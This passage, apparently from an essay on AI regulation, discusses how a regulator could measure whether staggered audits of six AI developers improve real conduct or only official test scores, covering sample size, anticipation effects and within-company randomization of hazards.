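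The developers still waiting for audits improve by two points anyway, so the regulator should subtract two points from the improvement at the audited developers. The remaining improvement on the official test is ten points whether or not conduct improved. On ordinary accounts, it is ten points if conduct improved and zero if only the record did. Real results will probably fall between the two. If the remaining improvement on ordinary accounts were four points, about 40% of the improvement on the official test would have reached customers.

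The third row is weaker evidence, since a developer that makes a real improvement may also stop as soon as it passes. The fourth depends on how many incidents outsiders can find. The regulator should therefore give most weight to the ordinary accounts and check whether the same pattern appears when audits reach the second and third pairs.

Six developers is a very small sample. If the regulator audited three first and three later, there would be only 20 ways to draw the groups, so even the strongest possible result would have a 5% chance of arising from the draw alone. If the developers were audited in three pairs, one after another, there would be 90 possible orders, which cuts that chance to about 1%. But each step would then depend on two companies, and one unusual model release could hide the effect or imitate it. Sending each model a million requests instead of 400 would measure each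 company more precisely, but the sample would still be six companies.

Developers still waiting to be audited may also improve early because they know audits are coming, or copy safeguards from the audited companies. Either would make the audits look less effective than they are. If a waiting developer turned out to have a severe hazard, the regulator would have to step in and lose part of its comparison. None of the four measurements would show whether audits prevent catastrophes, which will probably be too rare to count at six companies over two years.

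The regulator could get more data by also drawing lots within each company, for instance to decide which 10 of 20 hazards to audit closely. With six companies, that gives 120 hazards to compare. But a developer might move engineers from the unaudited hazards to the audited ones, which would widen the difference between the two groups without making the company safer overall. The regulator would need to track the average across all 20 hazards as well as that difference.
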